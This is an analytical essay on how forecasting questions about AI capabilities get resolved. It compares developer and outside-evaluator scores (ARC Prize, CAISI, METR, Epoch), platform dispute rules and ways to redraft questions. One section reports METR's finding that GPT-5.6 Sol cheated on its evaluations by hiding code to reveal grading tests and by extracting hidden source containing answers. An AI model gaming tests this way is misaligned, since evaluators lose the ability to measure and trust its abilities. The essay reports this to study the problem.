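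OpenAI's launch table is harder to defend. It lists Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with a footnote explaining that Astra ran in OpenAI's harness. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol, compared with nearly thirteen times in the table. TNW admits that its own launch coverage repeated the mismatched comparison. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026), published on launch day, led with the lower score, so a resolver who relied on the press could have found a headline for either answer.

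### CAISI on DeepSeek's models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Because anyone can download the model, CAISI could run it on rented hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings instead of relying on a hosting company (CAISI, 2026).

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, gives a score of 90.1% on the science test GPQA Diamond, and CAISI measured 90%. CAISI reproduced this score to rule out faults in its own installation. The match makes it less likely that a faulty installation explains CAISI's lower scores on other tests, although a question-and-answer test wouldn't reveal a problem with the harness for longer tasks.

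DeepSeek reports a score of 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and CAISI reports 74%. DeepSeek used its own harness, with a command-line tool and a file editor, and allowed up to 500 steps and 512,000 tokens of context. CAISI used a standard agent from Inspect, a public testing toolkit, with a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens. CAISI doesn't accuse DeepSeek of inflating its results, and notes that its own scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, harnesses and budgets.

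The larger disagreement is about how far V4 trails the best American models. DeepSeek's results put V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI estimated each model's overall ability with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

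*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. The computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a lead of 200 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about three. V4 came out at 800 and Opus 4.6 at 999. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76% of the time.

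That single number hides a pattern in the results:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
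| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% |

V4 matches or beats Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science but falls well behind in hacking, in abstract reasoning and on PortBench, where models rewrite programs in another language. CAISI gave its five domains equal weight. Tests of mathematics and science alone would have shown hardly any lag behind Opus 4.6, so the measured lag depends heavily on who picks the tests.

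A good reason to prefer CAISI's average is that CAISI committed to its suite before it saw V4's results, while DeepSeek chose what to include in its own report. CAISI also used two tests with unpublished tasks, PortBench and part of ARC-AGI-2, and V4 trailed by 16 or 17 points on each. DeepSeek may have tuned the model for well-known public tests, or the unpublished tests may require skills that V4 lacks.

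But DeepSeek can't rerun PortBench, just as outsiders can't rerun a developer's private test. The chart CAISI uses to contrast its results with DeepSeek's also shows only benchmarks on which V4 lags. CAISI is independent of DeepSeek and has no stake in its sales, but it isn't a neutral party in the competition between the United States and China. Its parent agency, NIST, explains that the president's AI plan directs CAISI to evaluate China's leading models.

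CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) presents the developer's claims about the Chinese model beside CAISI's own findings. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. It disagreed with Z.ai's claim that the model's coding ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, because GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, well below even Opus 4.6. Z.ai had published no results for hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, three of the four areas that CAISI examined, so CAISI had no developer results to compare with its own in those areas.

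### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person would need to complete it. METR runs the model on software tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities were difficult to estimate because it cheated. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In some tasks, Sol hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depends on how it treats the runs in which Sol cheated.

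| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several long tasks, which were the most useful for estimating a horizon this long. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

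The disagreement is between scoring rules that METR applied to one set of runs, so these numbers don't contradict anything OpenAI reported. The choice of rule can still decide a forecast, such as Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, which offers a choice of ranges for the highest horizon of any model released by August 31. Sol falls in the range from 8 to 12 hours by METR's standard method, and in the top range, 24 hours or more, by either of the other two. The question follows METR's "headline" result, but METR had published three figures and declined to endorse any of them.

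A 24-hour cut-off has a second problem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so a model could pass 24 hours without METR being able to show it. People at METR had anticipated this. A comment on the Manifold question quotes a rough poll of about a dozen staff, who gave a similar question about the end of 2026 only about a 60% chance of avoiding an ambiguous resolution.

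### The same evidence against a threshold

METR was firmer about what Sol couldn't do. It didn't believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research, or that the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Because its own measurement provided little support for these conclusions, METR relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

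Thirteen days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) went further and said that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached High in self-improvement, the level below Critical. The two statements are compatible, but METR had confirmed only part of OpenAI's determination, because METR's summary doesn't address whether Sol was High. A question that required METR to endorse OpenAI's determination couldn't resolve YES on this evidence.

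An imprecise measurement can still support a firm judgement if every plausible value is far from the threshold. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI coding model, it estimated a time horizon of 75 to 350 minutes and concluded that the model was a low-risk incremental improvement. Even 350 minutes was too short to change that conclusion. Sol's figures ran into hundreds of hours, so METR had to rely on other evidence.

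In August 2026, METR and Anthropic disagreed over whether Anthropic's research had sped up enough to cross the company's threshold, which is the closest thing to a real dispute over a determination. A forecasting question about what Anthropic had declared would have stayed open until the November filing, while a question about whether it had actually crossed the threshold would have left the resolver relying on two well-informed organizations that were both uncertain.

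METR agreed with OpenAI, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the post before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A developer's right to block conclusions makes published agreement weaker evidence, even if the developer rarely uses it. If a fifth of reviews were unfavourable and developers blocked half of those, 89% of published reviews would be favourable instead of 80%.

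### The developer's case and the outsider's

Developers know how to get the most out of their models. OpenAI understood that Sol was failing at puzzle games because of the harness. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt supplied by Z.ai, the model's developer. Outside evaluators also often depend on the developer for access. METR could see Sol's unedited reasoning and test a version without guardrails only because OpenAI provided both.

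Without that help, an outside evaluator's results can reflect problems with access rather than the model's ability. DeepSeek had such problems when it tested rival models for its V4 report. It left some entries blank for two Chinese models because their servers were too busy to respond, and it left GPT-5.4 out of its long-document tests because so many requests failed.

Outside evaluators have two advantages over developers. They don't profit from the score, and they can test every model in the same way. A developer can spend weeks tuning a harness for its own model and then run a rival's model with default settings, or copy the rival's score from another source, as OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 row shows. METR also reads the transcripts. A developer that counted Sol's cheating as success could have announced a time horizon of more than 270 hours.

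Uniform conditions aren't always fair. ARC Prize's Standard harness treats all models alike, but it deletes hidden reasoning, which handicaps a model trained to rely on that reasoning more than one that writes all its reasoning in its visible output. The foundation replies that a truly general intelligence should be able to cope with such an interface. That is reasonable for a test of generality, but less so for a customer who will use the model in OpenAI's own products.

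The developer's score is the better guide to what a model can achieve with good tools, if someone else has checked it, as ARC Prize did for Astra. The outside evaluator's score is better for ranking companies. When the question is whether a model is dangerous, the higher of the two scores deserves more weight, since weak elicitation can hide an ability and an attacker may find a better harness. This doesn't apply to scores that come from cheating, such as reading the answer key, because they don't measure the ability in question.

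### The same cases under four rules

Resolution criteria can leave out all of these considerations. There are four possible rules: a question can resolve on the developer's report alone, a named outside evaluator's report alone, any credible report, or only a result that both the developer and the evaluator confirm. The table applies these rules to invented questions about the cases above, each with a deadline of December 31, 2026. A missing report counts as NO.

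| Question | Developer only | Named outside evaluator only | Any credible report | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does Astra score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3? | YES on launch day | YES if the adapter counts, otherwise NO at 62.7% | YES on launch day | Depends on the harness |
| Does Sol have a time horizon above 24 hours? | NO unless OpenAI publishes one | NO by METR's standard method, though the resolver might annul | Up to the resolver | NO unless OpenAI publishes one |
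| Does V4 score at least 80% on SWE-bench Verified? | YES at 80.6% | NO at 74% | YES | NO |
| Does V4 score at least 90% on GPQA Diamond? | YES | YES | YES | YES |

A question resolves YES earliest if it accepts any credible report, because the first qualifying one is enough. That is usually the developer's, though METR published its findings on Sol before OpenAI's system card came out. A question that requires reports from both the developer and an outside evaluator can't resolve YES until the later one is published.

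Naming a single outside evaluator can also cause delay, since nobody can make it run the test. In Manifold's *Will GPT-5.1 have a longer METR time horizon than Gemini 3?*, the creator promised to annul the question if METR seemed unlikely to measure both models and to extend it if METR seemed likely to do so eventually, so forecasters were also predicting METR's schedule.

The probabilities of the four rules are linked. If *D* is the event that the developer reports a passing score in time and *E* the event that the evaluator does, then

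P(*D* or *E*) + P(*D* and *E*) = P(*D*) + P(*E*)

Suppose a forecaster gives the developer a 60% chance of reporting a pass, the evaluator a 40% chance, and a 35% chance that both will. The chance that at least one reports a pass must then be 65% (60 + 40 − 35). Anyone who forecasts all four versions of a question can use this sum to check their numbers for contradictions.

The choice of rule matters most when a model's true score is close to the cut-off. If the score is exactly at the cut-off, and the developer and the evaluator are each equally likely to report a result above or below it, relying on either one alone gives YES half the time. If their errors are independent, accepting any report above the cut-off gives YES 75% of the time, and requiring both gives YES 25% of the time. With five credible testers instead of two, accepting any report gives YES 97% of the time, because each additional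 tester is another chance for random error to produce a score above the cut-off.

Someone must also decide which reports are credible. In Manifold's *Sudden jump in AI long-horizon capabilities (1-4 hr version)*, which resolved YES, the creator defaulted to reports from OpenAI, METR and other large organisations, but would accept another group's demonstration if more than 90% confident that it was accurate. The creator also promised not to bet, which was sensible because the answer could depend heavily on that confidence.

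A rule requiring the two scores to agree works only if "agree" means that both pass the cut-off. Scores of 90.1% and 89.9% agree in the ordinary sense but fall on opposite sides of a 90% cut-off.

### Disputes and corrections

Platforms differ in who makes the final decision. On Metaculus, the administrators decide, and they can change a resolution if they later find it was wrong given the evidence available at the time. Other sites sometimes rely on their decisions. For example, Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* follows Metaculus' resolution of a question about METR's figures, so Metaculus' administrators would settle a dispute about METR's method for people who had bet on Manifold.

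On Manifold, the person who wrote the question normally resolves it, and moderators can step in. Some questions name someone else, such as *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, which gives Eli Lifland the final judgement and lets him include models released in 2026 but evaluated later. The question also keeps the 2025 survey's ban on unfair advantages, which would presumably rule out the 270-hour figure for Sol.

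Traders who all trusted the same source argued over Manifold's *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time*, a question about whether progress would slow to that pace for at least four months before 2026. One calculated a doubling time of 6.5 months from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5 and assumed that the question had already resolved YES. Another replied that o3 had been slightly above the trend, which made the later growth look slow. A third looked for new record-holders that had doubled an earlier record within six months, found three, and concluded that a YES was not yet possible.

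METR's data supported all of these calculations because the criteria didn't specify how to measure a doubling time over four months. The trader who had counted doublings asked the creator whether the 50% or the 80% horizon applied. Manifold's page for the question lists the answer as the 50% horizon, dated November 30, 2025, a month before the deadline. A late clarification like this helps new traders but can hurt anyone who already bet on another reasonable reading.

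On Polymarket, someone proposes an answer, and the market pays out if nobody challenges it. After repeated challenges, holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token, vote on the answer. NexusFi, a trading site, says the full process takes four to six days. According to a Bloomberg report cited in Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets' Settlement Problem*, nine wallets control more than half of the tokens used in these votes.

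A June 2026 dispute over a Polymarket market raised a timing question that could easily arise with system cards. The market asked whether MicroStrategy, which holds bitcoin, would sell any by May 31. The Defiant (2026) reports that it sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and 31 and disclosed the sale on June 1. The price of YES rose to 81% within hours. According to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, Polymarket then posted a clarification that the deadline applied to when a sale was confirmed, and the price fell almost to zero. Traders twice challenged proposals to resolve the market as NO.

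By the same reasoning, a model that reached a threshold in December would not count if its system card came out in January. Lifland's rules for the doubling-time question would let him include a late measurement, so questions on the two sites could resolve differently given the same facts.

Polymarket's rules for some AI questions cover missing data. Polymarket Explorer's *Claude Mythos* shows a market on the model's first score on Arena's coding leaderboard. If the leaderboard is unavailable when the market is due to resolve, resolution is delayed until the first score appears. If none appears within seven days, the market resolves as NO. On Metaculus, a missing source would more likely lead to annulment.

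Corrections can cause disputes even when the first report was accurate. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* describes a market on whether a very large earthquake would happen before August. Someone proposed an answer soon after the US Geological Survey reported a qualifying earthquake. But the agency routinely revises its figures within hours, and traders can use even a small revision as grounds for a dispute. Developers also revise system cards, usually over weeks or months, so a market could pay out long before a correction appears.

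Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, decides outcomes itself. Its contracts name a source and have typically excluded revisions published after the contract expires. Traders get a final answer sooner, but they may have to accept a figure that its publisher has withdrawn.

A question can also set in advance the date of the figures it will use. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?* covers models released by February 28 and uses METR's figures as of April 30. This gave METR two months to finish its tests, and under the question's terms, later corrections could not change the answer.

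## Other resolution sources and better-written questions

Using METR's figures as they stand on a fixed date protects a question from later corrections, but it doesn't help if METR changes its tests before that date or never measures the model. Question writers who would rather not rely on a developer have four main alternatives: an outside evaluator's measurement, an index that combines many benchmarks, a panel of experts who judge the outcome later, and a named person who resolves the question at their discretion.

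| Source | Appears in time? | Accurate about what it measured? | Measures what the question meant? | Categories last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator | Not guaranteed | Usually, with corrections | Only for the kinds of task it uses | Until models outgrow the tasks |
| Composite index | Usually | As accurate as the scores it combines | Broad ability, not a particular skill | The scale shifts as new results arrive |
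| Expert panel | On a date set in advance | Yes, since votes are easy to count | Experts' opinion, which may be wrong | As long as the panel does |
| Named resolver | Usually | Depends on the evidence the resolver uses | Can follow the writer's intention | Can adapt to new categories |

### The AI 2026 Forecasting Survey

In the 2025 survey, four of the eleven questions depended on OpenAI's grades for its own models. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on January 25. Two of its questions use outside sources. One is about how quickly METR's time horizon doubles, and the other is about the highest score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

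Both questions have a clause for a changed method. In Manifold's copy of the METR question, the resolver switches to an updated set of tasks if it is "a clear successor with comparable difficulty for questions at the same horizon length". Under the looser rule in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, the resolver uses Epoch AI's latest official scores at the end of the year, even if the method has changed. The resolver may adjust the scores "as deemed appropriate to be comparable to the current scores", or annul the question, only if the meaning of the scores has changed.

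Other writers point to a web page. A Manifold list of possible events in 2026 defines METR's time horizon as the figure at a 50% success rate "according to this source", and FrontierMath scores as the top result on Epoch AI's leaderboard. Such questions are quick to resolve and leave the resolver little to decide, but forecasters must predict the publisher's revisions as well as the models' performance.

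### How METR's figures moved

METR first changed the method behind the survey's METR question four days after the survey closed. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released on January 29, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The larger set narrowed the uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.5, then the leading model, by lowering the upper bound from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the estimate also rose, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes.

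That rise makes later progress look slower. The resolver takes the models that set a new record in the twelve months up to the latest record, fits a straight line to the logarithm of their time horizons, and calculates the doubling time from the slope. For simplicity, suppose there are only two records, Opus 4.5 and a model with a 20-hour horizon exactly a year later. The doubling time is 5.8 months if Opus 4.5's horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes, but 6.3 months if it is 5 hours 20 minutes. Those two results fall in different ranges on Manifold.

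The formula also produces a result if METR stops measuring. One trader calculated that if METR had published nothing after Claude Opus 4.6, the question would have resolved at 3.7 months, based on seven earlier records. Nobody would have annulled it, and the result would have looked like a measurement of 2026. METR did not stop, but its tracker warns that full coverage isn't guaranteed and lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a figure. Each evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks, because METR must repair broken tasks and check for cheating.

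On March 3, METR corrected a mistake in its statistics. It assumes that a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

where *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR should have chosen the *h* and β that best fit the results. Instead, its software also penalised large values of β, so every curve came out a little too flat.

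For a strong model, a flatter curve means a longer time horizon, because the model succeeds at most of METR's tasks and the curve must be extended to find where it would start to fail. If a model completes 80% of three-hour tasks, the formula gives *h* = 3 × 4^(1/β), which is 12 hours if β is 1 and 14 hours if β is 0.9. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), fixing the mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

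METR now puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at just under 12 hours. If the full 20% cut applied to it, the original figure was about 15 hours. A question on whether any model would pass 13 hours could then have resolved YES when METR added Opus 4.6 on February 20, but a resolver who waited two weeks would have left it open. The correction also made growth look slower, because it cut recent models' horizons by a larger percentage. Cutting every horizon by the same percentage would have left the doubling time unchanged, since the ratios between horizons would have stayed the same.

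The corrected figures still depend heavily on METR's choices. Using only the tasks that METR keeps private would lower Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Even counting all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes would lower the horizon, from 12 hours to 9, because the curve would no longer have to fit those easy failures and could be steeper. A resolver allowed to "adjust" a time horizon could therefore defend a wide range of answers.

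METR's own range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In a note for METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors had already complained that many people overstate its precision.

The tasks were also becoming too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, and in May METR added its warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Saturation is worse for an open question than a correction, because METR can keep publishing figures that don't settle the question.

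METR published new measurements on November 20. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the added tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

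The resolver must decide whether this is the survey's "clear successor". The longer tasks don't disqualify it, because the clause compares difficulty only between tasks of the same length. The open-ended tasks are a problem, because models do worse on work that needs judgement than on coding that takes a person just as long. Counting them towards the horizon could make a model's new figure lower than its old one. Using only the old tasks would keep the figures comparable, but the best models would exceed the 16-hour limit. I expect a careful resolver to calculate the doubling time both ways and worry only if the answers fall in different ranges.

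A fallback source helps only if it is independent of the primary source. The figures on Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page come directly from METR's analysis, so a question that named METR first and Epoch second would still depend on METR alone.

An outside evaluator may also depend on the developer. When METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to report the redactions and to say which conclusions depended on them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics still doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic while relying on the company's cooperation. This dependence matters much less for time horizons of public models, which METR can measure without a company's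 internal data.

### Epoch's index and its corrected benchmark

A composite index depends less on any one benchmark. Epoch's index combined 37 benchmarks at the time of the 2026 survey, so it could continue without several of them. But Epoch estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, so a new result can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. The score of OpenAI's o1 was 142.3 in one edition of Epoch's tables and 142.7 in a later one.

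Manifold's ranges for the top score in 2026 are five points wide. If the score is equally likely to be anywhere within a range, a shift of 0.4 points moves it into the next one 8% of the time. This risk is small, and the survey's rule of using whatever Epoch reports at year-end handles it well. A change of scale would be harder to handle, because if Epoch reset the index so that a different model defined 150, a forecast of 170 would mean something else, and the resolver would have to convert the new scores back to the old scale.

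FrontierMath changed far more than the index. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Tier 4, the hardest part, went from 50 problems to 43. The best Tier 4 score in December 2025 had been 18.8%, so an open question might have been whether any model would reach 60%. In the extreme case where 42% of the old problems were impossible to get right, the highest possible score would have been 58%, and the answer would have had to be NO until Epoch corrected the problems. Many of the errors were probably milder, but a correction on this scale can still change what a cut-off means.

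A question writer could specify the benchmark version in advance, but that works only if Epoch keeps testing new models on a version it knows to be faulty. Using the corrected version guarantees that scores will be available, but it penalises forecasters who had noticed the faults. If a correction comes out while a question is open, the fairest solution may be to report both scores for models tested on both versions. The resolver can then annul the question if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

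Even a stable index can measure something other than what people care about. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on METR's chart and Epoch's index with data on how staff use AI inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than the extrapolations imply. At an 80% success rate, the length of tasks AI could complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast. Naam may be right that real work is messier than benchmarks, but his check on these outside sources depends on data the developers chose to release, and he notes that Anthropic has published nothing as detailed.

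### Resolution by a panel

Some questions have no test that can resolve them. To forecast how fast AI would progress by the end of 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid version, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute asked LEAP, its panel of more than 300 experts, to predict what percentage of panellists would choose each description as the closest to reality in December 2030.

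The experts' average prediction for rapid progress was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. The institute revised the report, which now gives 23% as the predicted share of panellists who will choose "rapid".

Let *p* be a respondent's probability of rapid progress. Let *s*₁ be the share of panellists they expect to choose "rapid" if it happens, and *s*₀ the share they expect to choose it if it doesn't. The institute scores answers by squared error, so the best answer is the expected share,

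*p* × *s*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *s*₀

Someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 15% if it doesn't, should answer 21.5%. Someone who gives it a 20% chance, with shares of 95% and 3%, should answer 21.4%. Their answers are almost identical, even though the second person thinks rapid progress is twice as likely. Forecasts that resolve on a developer's report have the same effect, because they combine a belief about the models with a belief about who will describe them and how.

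Some respondents probably didn't do this calculation. The question was more than three pages long, most of it describing the three scenarios, and one experienced forecaster later said he had misread it. Even the report's footnote described a different question, about the probability that panellists would choose "rapid". We therefore can't infer from the 23% what the experts believed about AI.

The institute had a good reason to ask the question this way, because people in 2030 may still disagree about how fast AI progressed. That would make a direct forecast of progress impossible to score, but a forecast of the panel's vote could still be scored by counting. A panel can also judge abilities that no benchmark covers, and a developer can't affect the question by renaming a tier. But the question takes years to resolve, and the panellists may tend to vote in line with their own earlier forecasts.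 Their successors may also interpret the scenarios differently.

One critic suggested asking respondents for both the probability of each scenario and a prediction of the panel's vote. Only the vote prediction could be scored, but readers would also get the scenario probabilities they wanted, and a large gap between the two would show that a respondent has little trust in the panel.

### The resolver's position

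A single ruling by AI Digest could settle the same question in several places. Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved* copied the 2025 survey's RE-Bench question and named AI Digest as its resolution source, so traders were betting on AI Digest's decision as well as on the models. Sharing a ruling saves work and prevents splits like the one over CBRN, where AI Digest and Metaculus treated the same wording differently.

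Copying another platform's resolution also hides mistakes. Suppose three platforms resolve the same question independently, and each has a 5% chance of misreading it. There is a 14% chance that at least one gets it wrong, and the disagreement will usually prompt a second look. If all three copy one resolver, the chance of a mistake is only 5%, but a mistake makes all three markets wrong, with no disagreement to prompt a second look. Anyone who later treats the markets as three separate tests of forecasters' skill also counts one decision three times.

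A platform may settle a market before the body whose ruling it is meant to copy has ruled. Manifold ran a second version of the RE-Bench market with prizes that users could turn into cash. In February 2025 it closed its cash-prize business and settled that market by splitting the payout between the ranges. The range that proved correct, 1.0 to 1.2, received 20%, while the range above it received 28%. The play-money version stayed open.

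A shared resolver may apply different rules to different questions. The 2025 survey's RE-Bench question allowed repeated attempts, but the 2026 survey's METR question doesn't, because human engineers can't grade their work automatically. METR's time horizon tasks include the RE-Bench tasks, so the same run could be acceptable for one question and unfair for the other.

Resolvers may also have a stake in the answer. Eli Lifland has disclosed that he both resolved the 2025 survey and forecast in it. He was anonymous on the leaderboard, so he couldn't gain publicly from his own rulings, but his colleagues could. AI Futures Project reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Lifland also had a less personal interest in the results because he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development, and Epoch AI describes the survey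 as a way of tracking something like that scenario's worldview.

His rulings don't clearly favour that worldview, though three are too few to be sure. AI Digest's reversals on CBRN and OSWorld both moved the results towards faster progress, but each had a reasonable basis in the criteria. On RE-Bench, Larsen and Kokotajlo did poorly because they had expected faster progress. The resolver could have cited the two untested tasks as a reason to look for a higher score or annul the question, but AI Digest accepted 1.13.

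This field is small enough that such overlaps are hard to avoid. Epoch AI supplied some of the figures behind the 2025 survey and co-wrote the analysis of its results with the two organisations that ran it. In January, Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for 2026, including one of METR's time horizon. By the following month she worked at METR, as Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) discloses. She later decided that AI had already disproved her prediction that it wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, which prompted her to review her other predictions. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that the case turned out "more ambiguous than I assumed".

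Disclosure lets readers examine close calls more closely, but it doesn't change who makes them. Survey organizers could ask someone who hasn't made a forecast to decide those cases, and publish the reasons before anyone calculates the scores. That would take a few days and one more person.

### Redrafting a weak question

Consider the question "Will a developer report that a model has reached its top cyber level by the end of 2027?" It is already out of date, because OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September 2026, and nothing in the wording excludes that. A better version needs a start date and a list of developers:

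> Between January 1 and December 31, 2027, will Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI report that one of its models has the cyber ability defined below?

The writer then copies in a description of the ability, so that a developer can't change the question by editing its framework:

A model with this ability can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

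This follows OpenAI's definition of Critical. It makes the question much longer, and since the four companies write their own definitions, the resolvers will have to compare texts that don't quite match. Precautionary wording needs a rule of its own:

> A statement that the developer cannot rule out the ability, or is treating the model as if it had it, does not count.

Requiring a firm statement can delay resolution. Astra would have counted 25 days later under this rule than under one that accepted "cannot rule out", and some models may never get a firm statement. The question writer can recover the lost information by adding an otherwise identical question that also accepts precautionary statements. If forecasters give that question a 50% chance and this version 30%, the difference implies a 20% chance that at least one of the four developers will make a precautionary statement that year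 but none will make a firm one.

> A report that a model has reached a tier counts if the tier's published definition requires the ability above, whatever the tier is called. If the definition is unclear on this, three named resolvers decide by majority.

This clause keeps the question usable when a company renames its tiers, but it gives the resolvers a lot of discretion. If each of the three resolvers independently has an 80% chance of reading a new tier as the writer intended, the majority will do so about 90% of the time. People from the same circle will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement will be smaller.

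> The developer may use any harness, budget and number of attempts, with safeguards on or off. A report does not count if it depends on runs in which the model obtained the answers or tampered with the scoring.

Generous conditions suit a question about danger because an attacker can also keep trying and build better tools. Stating them adds little length to the question and avoids disputes over pass@k. The ban on cheating is harder to enforce because resolvers won't see the transcripts and can exclude only the cheating that the developer or an outside evaluator discloses.

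> The resolvers rely on the developer's system cards and risk reports first, then its official announcements, then its filings with securities regulators. If two sources conflict, the one listed earlier prevails unless the developer has withdrawn it. Outside evaluators' findings, press reports and employees' personal statements do not count.

Without an order of sources, a resolver could find support for several dates. On November 6, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for automated research. The company didn't declare the threshold met until four days later. Cotra was speaking for herself and hadn't seen the unredacted evidence, but a resolver looking for a statement from "METR" could easily have used hers. The fixed order prevents this but causes some delay, since an old system card outranks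 a newer announcement until the company withdraws the card. The order also takes time to apply, and checking a year of documents from four companies will probably exceed Metaculus' fifteen-minute limit.

> The report must be public by the end of December 31, 2027 (UTC). Corrections to it count if they appear by January 31, 2028.

Forecasters may have to wait an extra month for a final answer, but the delay gives a developer time to fix an obvious error, and a correction in March can't reopen the question. A model doesn't count if it passes its tests in December but its system card is published in January, so a launch late in the year should raise a forecast less than a spring launch would.

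> If no qualifying report appears, the question resolves NO, even if a developer has stopped publishing evaluations. The resolvers annul the question only if at least two of them find that these rules do not determine the outcome.

If a company stops reporting, as happens when a developer rewrites its framework halfway through the year, annulling the question would mostly remove NOs. Counting a missing report as NO avoids that bias and leaves less to the resolvers' discretion. But the NO is then weaker evidence about the models, because one of the four companies may have built a model with this ability and not reported it.
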